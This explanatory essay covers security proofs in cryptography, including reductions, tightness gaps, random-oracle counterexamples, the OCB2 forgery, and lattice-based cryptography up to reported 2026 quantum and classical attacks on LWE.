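A security proof uses a reduction to relate a scheme's security game to a hardness assumption. The encryption scheme below is simple enough to show every step of the reduction.

### A reduction from start to finish

A pseudorandom generator G stretches a short random seed s into a long string G(s) that looks random. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), calls G (t, ε)-pseudorandom if no test that runs in time t can distinguish its output from a truly random string with advantage greater than ε. The advantage is the difference between how often the test answers "generated" on strings from G and how often it does so on truly random strings.

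A sender and receiver share a secret seed s. To encrypt a message M as long as G(s), the sender computes C = M ⊕ G(s), where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver computes C ⊕ G(s) to recover M. This is the one-time pad with a generated string in place of the random key, so a 128-bit seed can mask a message of a million bits.

Suppose an attacker wins the two-message game against this scheme with probability 1/2 + δ. The following test uses that attacker to find out whether a string r came from G.

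1. Run the attacker until it submits its two messages, m0 and m1.
2. Toss a fair coin to pick one of them, and give the attacker that message ⊕ r as the ciphertext.
3. If the attacker guesses correctly which message it was, answer "generated". Otherwise answer "random".

If r came from G, the attacker sees what it would see in the real game and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. If r is truly random, the ciphertext is a one-time pad encryption, which reveals nothing about the message, so the attacker is right half the time. The test's advantage is the difference between these two probabilities, δ. The test takes barely longer to run than the attacker. So if no test of 2^80 steps has an advantage above 2^−40, no attacker with slightly fewer than 2^80 steps can win with probability above 1/2 + 2^−40.

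The test only gives the attacker inputs and reads its guess. It doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so the theorem covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

But the theorem covers only a game in which the attacker sees a single ciphertext, so attacks outside that game can succeed even though the proof is correct. If the correspondents reuse a seed, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel G(s), leaving M ⊕ M′, which is often enough to reconstruct both messages. An attacker can also flip a bit of the message by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext, and the receiver cannot tell.

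### What makes a good assumption

Naor points out that a proof like this shows only that either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false. The proof is still more useful than simply assuming that the scheme is secure because, as Barak (2017) explains in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, reductions let a great many schemes depend on a few simple, widely studied assumptions. By his rough count, fewer than 30 of the nearly 800 pages in Goldreich's two-volume textbook deal with specific assumptions.

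Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined them, they did not know whether any hard problem had such a proof, and Goldreich thinks an uninformed person would guess that none does. Researchers later proved that such proofs exist for hard problems if one-way functions exist. The theorem thus derives a much stranger claim from one that people find easy to believe, that some processes are hard to reverse.

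A security proof loses its benefit if its assumption is as complicated as the scheme. Naor imagines a cryptographer, Alice, who bases the security of her new signature scheme on the assumption that nobody who has seen many of its signatures can produce another one. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure.

Naor's remedy is to prefer assumptions that are falsifiable by a public challenge. If such an assumption is false, somebody should be able to show this by solving a published puzzle whose solution anyone can check quickly. For factoring, Naor publishes a hash function, which maps numbers to shorter strings, and a target string. The solver may factor any product of two primes of the right length that hashes to the target. Publishing a single random product would not be enough, because an algorithm that factors only one product in a million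 would refute a strong enough assumption but almost certainly fail on that puzzle. The hash puzzle gives such an algorithm many products to try, and checking an answer still takes only a multiplication, a hash and a test that the factors are prime.

Other assumptions are harder to test. To challenge a pseudorandom generator, Naor would publish many pairs of strings, each with one random string and one generated string, and ask which is which. Someone has to keep the answers secret, and detecting an advantage of 2^−40 over guessing would take around 2^80 pairs. Some assumptions fit none of Naor's categories. One is that for every program that produces a certain kind of number pair, another program produces the same pair and also outputs the secret exponent behind it. To refute this, a critic would have to find a program of the first kind and show that no matching second program exists.

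After a sharp rise in the number of new assumptions, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) built on Naor's classification in *Cryptographic Assumptions*. Their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the scheme that uses it. Otherwise, they warn, cryptographers could end up proving a scheme secure by assuming that it is secure.

New assumptions also attract little scrutiny. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) explain why researchers have little incentive to study them. Solving an exotic problem may only invalidate one proof and leave the scheme itself unbroken. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, which makes the researcher's work irrelevant.

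### Loose reductions

The reduction for the masked message is tight, so the test is about as fast and as successful as the attacker. Many reductions are much looser. Suppose an attacker runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as T′ε/(Tε′), which measures how much more work the algorithm needs per success than the attacker does.

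Suppose that solving the hard problem takes 2^128 operations and the gap is 2^40. An attack that takes W operations would yield a solution in 2^40·W operations. This contradicts the assumption only if 2^40·W is less than 2^128, so the theorem rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2^88 operations. The scheme has 88 bits of proved security, even if the best known attack takes 2^128 operations.

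An attack of 2^88 operations still requires about 30,000 times as many operations as Boneh and Shoup's 10,000 computers could perform in ten years. But if the designers had started from an 80-bit problem, the proved level would be 40 bits, and a single processor running four billion operations per second can perform 2^40 operations in under five minutes. To get a proved 128 bits despite the gap, they would need a 168-bit problem. For elliptic curves, that means n = 336 instead of 256, which makes the scheme slower. Standards bodies generally ignore the gap when they recommend key lengths.

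Reductions are often loose because a system has many users. The usual definitions have one user, but a real attacker may be satisfied with breaking any one of N. The reduction has to guess which user the attacker will break and embed the hard problem there. The guess is correct with probability 1/N, so the reduction loses a factor of N.

For message authentication codes, which attach a short keyed tag to each message, this loss corresponds to a real attack. The attacker gets all N users to tag the same message, then tries keys one after another and compares each resulting tag with all N users' tags at once. With 128-bit keys and 2^40 users, the attacker can expect to find one user's key after about 2^88 trials.

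In other cases, the gap probably doesn't indicate a real weakness. Koblitz and Menezes compare elliptic-curve systems in which everyone uses the same curve with systems in which each user picks a different one. A tight reduction shows that finding any one of the users' keys is as hard as finding a specific user's key, but the reduction works only when they all share a curve. Yet it defies common sense that sharing a curve would make keys safer.

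Asymptotic statements can hide a gap completely. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly squares a number modulo a large composite N and outputs a few bits each time. Theorists proved that it can safely output on the order of log log N bits per squaring, and others took this to mean nine bits for a 768-bit modulus. When Koblitz and Menezes put these figures into the best concrete theorems, one theorem guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was less than a huge negative number. The reductions behind lattice-based encryption have also mostly been asymptotic, and are very loose at practical sizes.

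A tight proof can still be misread. In 2006, Mihir Bellare published a new proof for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC. He concluded that NMAC with the hash function MD5 was secure for up to 2^44 queries on messages of up to about a million blocks. His reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. The the proof's assumption therefore had to hold against attackers who are given such information, and these attackers can do better than guessing keys. Koblitz and Menezes redid the calculation and got at most 2^22 queries, or about four million. This lower figure limits what the proof guarantees, whether or not anyone has found an attack.

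Goldreich, who disagrees with the two on most matters, also wants proofs to state how efficient a reduction is. He calls polynomial time a convenient convention and considers it a mistake to think that replacing one polynomial with another makes no difference in the theory.

### Random oracles

Many deployed schemes use a cryptographic hash function, a public function that condenses a message of any length into a short digest. Its designers want the digests to look random, but no one knows how to state exactly what kind of randomness every scheme needs. In 1993, Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed analysing such schemes in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with a black box that everyone, including the attacker, must query. The box returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever that input is repeated.

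Their proof for a signature scheme called Full Domain Hash shows why this helps. The scheme uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the owner of a secret key can invert. The signature on a message m is the value s for which f(s) equals the hash of m. The reduction receives a value y and has to invert f on it without the key. It runs a forger and answers the forger's hash queries itself. For most messages, it picks a random s and answers f(s), so it already has s as a valid signature if the forger requests one. For one randomly chosen message, it answers y. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the inverse of y.

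If the forger asks q hash questions, the reduction picks the right message about once in q times, so the gap is about 2^40 for a forger who computes 2^40 hashes. The proof also depends on the reduction seeing the forger's questions and choosing the answers. It can do neither with a real hash function, which is a short public program that an attacker can run in private and whose outputs nobody can choose.

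Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that a scheme can be provably secure with a random oracle and yet insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version of their construction adds a rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a program, runs it on the message itself and compares the result with the message's hash. If they match, the signer reveals the secret key. With a random oracle, no program can predict the hash except by luck, so the scheme stays secure. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message, which makes the two values match and the signer reveal the key.

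Nobody would deploy a signature scheme with such a rule, and for years all the known failures were artificial in this way. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a standard protocol from a family of proof systems in which a prover convinces a verifier that a program produced a certain output. Checking the proof takes the verifier much less work than running the program. The verifier sends random challenges that the prover cannot predict. The Fiat–Shamir transformation, introduced in 1986, removes this interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as a hash of the conversation so far. The result is secure in the random oracle model because the prover still cannot predict the challenges.

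The attackers wrote a program that computes the proof system's own hash function. The program can therefore compute the challenge in advance, which lets a dishonest prover construct a false claim that passes the check. Whatever hash function the developers choose, the attack works on some program. Any program can also be rewritten so that it behaves identically but lets a prover "prove" any output.

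Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), used the attack to explain how ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. However, Bruce Schneier did not expect practical breaks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, he called the affected situations slightly less weird than earlier ones but still highly contrived. The danger depends mainly on who writes the program. A company that proves statements about its own fixed and audited code faces little risk, but a blockchain that accepts programs from strangers has to rule out doctored ones.

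Koblitz and Menezes, the best-known critics of security proofs, nonetheless defend the random oracle model. They argue that decades of effort have produced no convincing failure of the model and that schemes designed to avoid it can be worse. For example, one RSA variant has a proof without random oracles, but anyone can create a public key that makes another person's signature verify as their own, which an impostor could use to claim someone else's lottery ticket. Goldreich wants to abolish the model, although he defends rigorous proofs. He considers it a good sanity check that people have come to mistake for evidence of security, and compares it to the bronze serpent that Moses made as a cure and King Hezekiah later destroyed because people worshipped it. He also warns against dismissing contrived counterexamples, since attacks that once seemed contrived have later harmed real systems.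 The 2025 attack somewhat strengthened his case.

Idealising other components can be riskier. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a Bluetooth pairing method in which two devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and then display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. His proof treated each point as a single object used to calculate the number, but the standard used only the point's x-coordinate. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attack in which someone between the devices changes both y-coordinates to zero. The displayed numbers still match, and there is a 25 percent chance that both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

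### The case of OCB2

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a fast method of authenticated encryption, which hides messages and detects tampering. It came with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018) how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption. They had been rereading the proof for educational purposes when they found a small flaw, which they first tried to repair because they believed the design was secure.

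The forgery takes only a few lines of algebra. OCB2 uses a block cipher E, which scrambles blocks of 128 bits under a secret key. For each message number it derives a secret mask L, and it uses multiples of L that satisfy 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let ℓ be the public block that encodes the length of a full block. A message of two full blocks, M1 and M2, becomes

*C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1) and C2 = M2 ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ)*.

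The scheme encrypts a message of one full block, M, as M ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and adds the tag E(6L ⊕ M) to detect tampering.

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is ℓ, so that C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ).
2. Under the same message number, the attacker sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext C1 ⊕ ℓ. The receiver removes E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and gets the message 2L ⊕ ℓ.
3. The correct tag for this message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ), which equals E(4L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker can compute it as C2 ⊕ M2 and attaches it to the forgery.

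An attacker can make an OCB2 receiver accept a message that nobody sent. OCB2's security proof relied on a theorem about a component that applies masks either on both sides of the cipher or only to its input. The theorem requires that a scheme never use the same mask in both ways, but OCB2 uses the mask 2L in both.

Inoue and Minematsu wrote that their attacks did not break OCB2's confidentiality. Within about two and a half weeks, two other researchers had extended the attack to recover entire messages. The four published their combined results in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019). Bernstein (2018), a cryptographer who designs widely used ciphers, called the story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had been recommending the later version OCB3 for years. The attacks do not work on OCB3 or the original OCB.

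### How common are wrong proofs?

Koblitz and Menezes list ten important schemes whose published proofs contained errors. Seven of those proofs appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, the field's leading conferences. An error in the proof for OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years.

The consequences of a flawed proof vary. Other researchers soon found a valid proof for OAEP's use with RSA. The proof for GCM, which protects much of the web's traffic, also had a flaw, and the researchers who discovered it repaired the proof, though with weaker bounds. XLS, a method for encrypting messages of awkward lengths, was completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it. A scheme with a flawed proof may still be secure, but Koblitz and Menezes recommend assuming it isn't until somebody shows otherwise.

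They mainly blame the way cryptographers publish. Conferences have strict deadlines, and authors put their proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. The number of new papers on the field's main preprint server rose from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 in 2018. Bellare and Rogaway themselves wrote that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable".

Proof-checking software can catch errors of deduction, such as an overlooked condition in a theorem, but people still have to check that the formal model fits the protocol. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections, has a mode in which the two parties start from a shared secret. Automated tools and human experts had both analysed this mode before Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found, in 2019, that an attacker could mislead one party about whom it was talking to by sending that party's messages back to it.

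### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes began their criticism in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich thought the *Journal of Cryptology* should publish the article only as a position paper. Koblitz and Menezes would not change the title to say it was one, and the editor-in-chief added a preface explaining that it was. When Koblitz made the argument in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, Goldreich, Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk replied with letters, which Luca Trevisan collected in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007).

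Part of the dispute is about words. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because outsiders expect a proof to be certain and may stop examining a scheme that has one. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", but he objects that "provable" is redundant. In his view, a scientist who cannot prove that a scheme is secure should call its security a conjecture.

Koblitz and Menezes disagree more deeply with Goldreich about what to do when proof and intuition conflict. They are willing to trust a scheme that differs slightly from one proved secure if the difference looks harmless. Goldreich objects that people understand why the original is secure only through the proof, so if the proof uses a certain bit, he asks how anyone can know that dropping it is safe. He adds that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and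 proofs, though he gives no count.

Koblitz and Menezes reply with cases in which designers trusted a proof too much. Krawczyk modified the key-agreement protocol MQV and left out a check on public keys because his proof did not seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Menezes found errors in the proof, and some versions of the new protocol were open to that attack. Koblitz and Menezes still want proofs, which they think rule out whole classes of attack and force designers to be precise. But they want designers to keep extra safeguards even where the proof does not use them.

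OCB2 offers evidence both for and against relying on security proofs. Its proof led people to trust a broken scheme for 14 years. But intuition did no better, since experts also believed in the design, and its close relatives with slightly different masks remain unbroken. The attackers found the flaw by reading the proof line by line, and they supplied new proofs with their proposed repairs.

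## Are lattice problems a firmer foundation?

A security proof needs a problem that is hard on average, but the instances that users draw at random might be unusually easy. For a few problems, another kind of reduction partly removes this risk by turning an algorithm that solves random instances into one that solves every instance. The random instances can then be easy only if the hardest ones are easy too. Lattice problems have the most far-reaching reductions of this kind. They also underlie the main standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand quantum attacks.

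### From random instances to every instance

The discrete logarithm problem, on which Diffie–Hellman key exchange depends, is the simplest example of the idea. Let p be a prime and g a number whose powers run through all the nonzero numbers modulo p. Computing h = g^x mod p is easy, and the problem is to recover x from h. If a program can do this for only 1 percent of all values of h, an attacker can use it to solve the problem for any h.

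1. Pick a random r and compute h·g^r, which equals g^(x+r).
2. Run the program on the result. Adding r makes the exponent uniformly random whatever x was, so the program has a 1 percent chance of success.
3. Check the program's answer y by computing g^y. If it is right, x is y − r modulo p − 1. If it is wrong, start again with a new r.

This takes about 100 tries on average, and the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is about one in 23,000. Problems with this property are called random self-reducible. For a given p and g, no exponent is much harder to find than a random one, so users needn't worry that only a few keys are strong.

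However, the reduction cannot move an instance from one prime to another, and some primes are weak, such as those for which p − 1 has only small factors. Factoring has no known reduction of this type, so a program that factors 1 percent of products gives no obvious way to factor the other 99 percent.

Self-reducibility also doesn't show that any instance is hard. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would compute discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a large quantum computer, which computes with quantum states instead of definite bits. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum, among them Akshima and Kiltz, published an algorithm in late October 2026 that computes discrete logarithms on elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The algorithm is subexponential, meaning that the exponent of its running time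 grows more slowly than the key length.

### Lattices and learning with errors

A lattice is the set of all points reachable from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. In two dimensions, the vectors (4, 1) and (5, 3) generate a lattice whose shortest nonzero vector is their difference, (1, 2), which is easy to find by hand. In hundreds of dimensions, with a basis of long vectors that point in similar directions, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest nonzero vector or even one nearly as short.

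The best known algorithms for finding the shortest vector exactly take time exponential in the dimension n. The LLL algorithm of 1982 runs in polynomial time, but the vector it finds may be exponentially longer than the shortest one. Other methods fall between these two, taking more time than LLL to find a shorter vector. Lattice cryptography depends on the difficulty of approximating the problem to within a factor polynomial in n, and all known algorithms for this still take exponential time on general lattices.

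Most lattice-based encryption uses a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The attacker gets a list of linear equations in secret numbers, but each right-hand side is slightly wrong. A Japanese explainer, 科学なるほど新聞's *格子暗号* (2026), has a small example with the secret a = 2, b = 3. Solving the correct equations 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14 by elimination gives the secret. If errors change the right-hand sides to 14 and 13, the same method gives a = 3.4 and b = 2.4. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination combines so many equations that the accumulated errors make the answer useless.

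Someone who knows the secret can still use such equations to read a message. In the same example, the true value of 4a + b is 11. A sender can encode a 0 as 4a + b = 12, which is nearly right, and a 1 as 4a + b = 17, which is far off. Both look like arbitrary equations to anyone else.

In LWE, the secret is a vector s of n numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random vector a and the number ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. For a given set of vectors a, the lists of numbers that error-free samples could produce form a lattice. The errors move the published list slightly off a lattice point, and finding the secret amounts to finding that point.

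LWE is random self-reducible in its secret s, by the same trick as for discrete logarithms. An attacker can pick a random vector t and add ⟨a, t⟩ to each right-hand side, which gives samples with the same errors and the random secret s + t.

### What Ajtai and Regev proved

Miklós Ajtai went much further in 1996 by connecting random instances of one problem to the worst instances of another. In the random problem, now called the short integer solution problem, the solver receives m random vectors a1, …, am modulo q and has to find small integers z1, …, zm, not all zero, such that z1·a1 + … + zm·am is zero modulo q. Ajtai proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances of this problem could be used to find short vectors in every lattice, to within a polynomial factor.

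A later, simplified form of the reduction starts with n independent lattice vectors, which may be long, and shortens them step by step.

1. Take the slanted box that the vectors span and divide each side into q equal parts. This gives q^n cells, and n numbers modulo q label each cell.
2. Pick a random lattice point and shift it by a small random offset. Add or subtract the sides of the box until the point lies inside. If the offset is wide enough to blur the gaps between lattice points, the point's position is almost uniformly random, and so is the label of its cell.
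3. Do this m times and give the labels to the solver, which returns the small numbers z1, …, zm.
4. Add up the corners of the m cells, multiplied by these numbers. Because the labels cancel modulo q, the sum is a lattice point.
5. Add up the m points without their offsets, multiplied by the same numbers. This sum is also a lattice point. The two sums differ only by a few offsets and cell widths, so their difference is a short lattice vector.

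The solver receives the cells but not the offsets, so it can't always make the two sums equal. The reduction replaces one of its long vectors with the new short one and repeats until the vectors are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. Step 2 matters most because it turns any lattice into uniformly random input for the solver.

Regev's 2005 theorem does the same for LWE, which lattice-based encryption relies on. Suppose the errors have size αq, and that this is at least 2√n. An efficient algorithm for LWE then yields an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates short vectors in every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n/α. The reduction needs a quantum computer even if the LWE algorithm runs on an ordinary one, so the theorem supports LWE only for people who believe that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. Chris Peikert removed the quantum step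 for some versions of the problem in 2009.

### What the reductions leave open

These theorems move the assumption from random instances to worst-case ones, but nobody has proved that the worst-case problem is hard. Researchers believe it is hard because decades of attempts to solve it have failed.

NP-hardness is unlikely to help either. Finding a lattice's shortest vector is NP-hard under randomized reductions, even to within a constant factor, but the security reductions for lattice cryptography need much larger factors. With errors of size 2√n and q = n², Regev's factor n/α is about n^2.5. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed that once the factor exceeds about √n, there are short proofs both that a lattice has a very short vector and that it has none. If a problem with this property were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it has no solution. The same unlikely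 consequence is an obstacle to basing one-way functions on P ≠ NP.

Deployed key sizes do not follow from the theorems either. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys, uses q = 3329, and its middle version has a total dimension of 768. Regev's theorem would require errors of size 2√768, or about 55, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22. The actual errors lie between −2 and 2 and have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold matters because in 2011 Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge gave a subexponential algorithm for LWE with errors well below √n, but it needs far more samples than ML-KEM provides.

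Even with larger errors, the reductions are too loose to guarantee anything at these sizes. Designers instead estimate how much computation the best known attack would need and choose parameters that make it impractical, as they do for factoring. The worst-case theorems are still useful evidence that uniformly random instances with moderate errors have no special weakness, whereas the designers of the knapsack cipher had no such evidence for their scheme.

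### Smaller keys from symmetry

An LWE scheme in dimension 768 uses a 768 × 768 table of random numbers, which has 589,824 entries. The public key doesn't have to include the table, since both sides can expand it from a short seed, but they still have to compute with all of it. Structured lattices shrink the table by deriving most of it from a small part.

Ring-LWE treats a row of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces x^n with −1. Multiplying by x then shifts the coefficients one place and moves the last one to the front with its sign reversed. For n = 4, the row (a, b, c, d) becomes (−d, a, b, c). Repeating this gives the remaining rows, so one row determines an n × n block. When n is a power of two, mathematicians call this system of polynomials a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n.

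Module-LWE uses a k × k grid of such blocks, where k is a small number called the rank. ML-KEM fixes n = 256 and uses rank 2, 3 or 4. At rank 3, nine polynomials with 256 coefficients each, or 2,304 numbers in total, replace the 589,824 entries, and fast multiplication methods shorten the computation. ML-KEM's public key at this level is 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, needs 15,632 bytes for a comparable level. The difference matters because browsers and servers exchange such keys whenever they open a connection. ML-DSA, the companion standard for signatures, uses the same kind of ring for the same reasons.

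Worst-case reductions also exist for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, but they cover only lattices with the same symmetry. If symmetry makes all of those lattices easy, the reductions remain true but give no protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published both standards in 2024, in effect bet that symmetry does not make them easy. Some evidence supported the bet. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure and treat the lattice as a generic one. But there were also warnings, since by 2016 researchers had found efficient quantum algorithms for finding short vectors in certain special lattices from number theory.

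In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls asking people in 2022 "why dance on the ledge?" when they could accept larger keys. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that by the end of 2026, ML-KEM protected about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare.

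### Chen's algorithm

The first of three recent challenges came on 10 April 2024, when Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for plain LWE that did not depend on symmetry. Regev's reduction would have turned it into an algorithm for approximating lattice problems on every lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Until then, nobody had even a subexponential quantum algorithm for any polynomial factor.

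*Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) used bell-shaped quantum states whose width is a complex number. A quantum Fourier transform, which exposes hidden periods, usually makes such states look chaotic, but for carefully chosen widths it produces sharp, evenly spaced peaks. A nine-step subroutine was meant to extract one linear equation in the secret and the errors from these peaks. About n runs would give enough equations to solve for both by Gaussian elimination.

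Even if the algorithm had worked, it would not have broken Kyber, the predecessor of ML-KEM. With errors as small as Kyber's, it needed a modulus q of at least about n², which for n = 768 is about 177 times Kyber's modulus. But an attack that worked at q = n² would have left little reason to trust the assumption at smaller moduli.

The mistake was in the ninth step, which extracts the equation. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found it independently, and Chen withdrew the claim within days (Ivezic, 2026, *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper*). The first eight steps produce a quantum state that carries information about the secret, but nobody has found a way to extract the equation from it.

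### Simon's algorithm

The second challenge came from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm helped lead Shor to his. In August 2026 Simon posted a draft in which he claimed to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Each sample in this problem is a quantum state that combines two numbers, y and y + s modulo N, where y is chosen at random for each sample and the shift s stays the same. The task is to find s, but measuring a sample directly yields only one of the two numbers, which gives no information about s.

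Regev had shown in 2004 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would yield one for certain lattice problems. The best known method, which Greg Kuperberg published in 2005, takes time 2^O(√log N). That is subexponential in the length of N, but Regev's reduction produces values of N about n² bits long, so solving the lattice problems this way still takes time exponential in n.

Simon's paper was a preliminary draft that only sketched several proofs, and cryptographers went through it on a public chat server. Ivezic's *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) follows their work day by day. Daniel Apon found that one lemma treated quantities as independent when they weren't. Another participant noticed that the proof of the next lemma replaced a sum of positive and negative terms with something that could never be negative. The sign mattered because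 if the true value were close to −1, the algorithm would return the wrong bit every time, and repeating it would only reinforce the error.

A better proof might have closed these gaps. But on 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed that the algorithm itself could not be both correct and fast. A Fourier transform turns each sample into a random label, which the attacker can read, and a quantum bit that depends on the label and the shift s. After its third step, Simon's algorithm no longer used the labels, and everything it had kept could be reconstructed from roughly the top third of each label's bits. They proved that any algorithm of this design that keeps so little information about the labels can guess the last bit of s with an advantage of at most about 2^(−n/3). Simon's algorithm was therefore either wrong or took at least about 2^(n/9) steps.

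They released code that lets a computer check the result. Simon's paper had credited Ragavan with help on the consequences for lattices. In October Simon added a note about the refutation and posted a revised version of his paper, but the refutation has not been withdrawn.

Other work on these problems has held up. At the Crypto 2025 conference, Shi Bai and colleagues presented a quantum algorithm for a generalized dihedral coset problem that runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n to a power of log n, when the modulus is a power of two. *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026) extends this approach to powers of any fixed prime and to a version of LWE in which the samples are quantum states. Both algorithms need a quasi-polynomial number of samples, more than the known reduction from ordinary LWE can supply, so they do not reduce the security of ordinary LWE.

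### Anthropic's papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices whose results an internal research version of its Claude model had found, along with Lean versions of the proofs. News had leaked beforehand. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted a hash of the first paper's title in order to prove later that he knew it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible wordings until one gave the same hash. (The hash gave little protection because titles are not random inputs.)

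The first paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, had seen the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states the running time, up to polynomial factors, for rank k over a power-of-two cyclotomic ring of degree n:

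*n^(poly(k) · log n)*

Here poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. For any fixed rank, the time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. Earlier attacks take time exponential in n.

The rank and the constants multiply the exponent, log₂ n. Without that multiplier, attacking a ring of degree 256 would take 256^8, or 2^64, operations, which is well within reach of a large machine. CIRG's members used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. They concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the multiplier must be well above 15. The smallest version of ML-KEM is designed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, so the older attacks need far fewer operations than the new one, though still far too many to carry out.

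The attack improves relative to older ones as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping n at 256. Going from rank 2 to rank 4 doubles the total dimension but also increases poly(k), so the new attack needs more computation too. FN-DSA, a third lattice standard that NIST is preparing, uses degree 512 or 1024, and raising the degree does favour the attack. Ryan notes that these degrees are also much smaller than the extremely large ones at which the attack would have an advantage.

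Hardware is a further obstacle. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports Cloudflare's estimate that the algorithms need at least billions of error-corrected quantum bits. Today's machines have on the order of thousands of uncorrected ones.

According to CIRG, the other three papers strengthen the theoretical foundation for cryptography on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also said it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. The strength of evidence from a failed search depends on how hard the model searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to report such efforts in future.

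### Slightly subexponential attacks on ordinary computers

Two other results from autumn 2026 need no quantum computer. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm that solves unstructured LWE in time and memory 2^Θ(n / ln ln n). It works when the errors are very small or when the modulus is larger than any polynomial in n. The improvement over exponential time is slight, because ln ln n is about 1.9 for n = 768 and reaches 5 only when n exceeds 10^64. Hu's analysis requires independent random vectors, so it does not directly cover ML-KEM, which relies on Module-LWE, where the rows depend on one another.

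The other line of attack uses the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and does exploit structure. The cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT work out the details in November. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, first treats Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. The attack rewrites the noisy equations as a network of logical constraints and applies the new counting algorithm to it. Because one polynomial determines a whole block of equations, the network needs only about n·r connections per sample, where r is the number of binary digits that the attack keeps from each coefficient. With one sample, the running time is

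*2^O(nr / √log(nr))*,

which is subexponential in n if the errors are small enough. The attack inherits the counting algorithm's astronomical thresholds, so Smart's document gives no key size at which it would beat existing methods.

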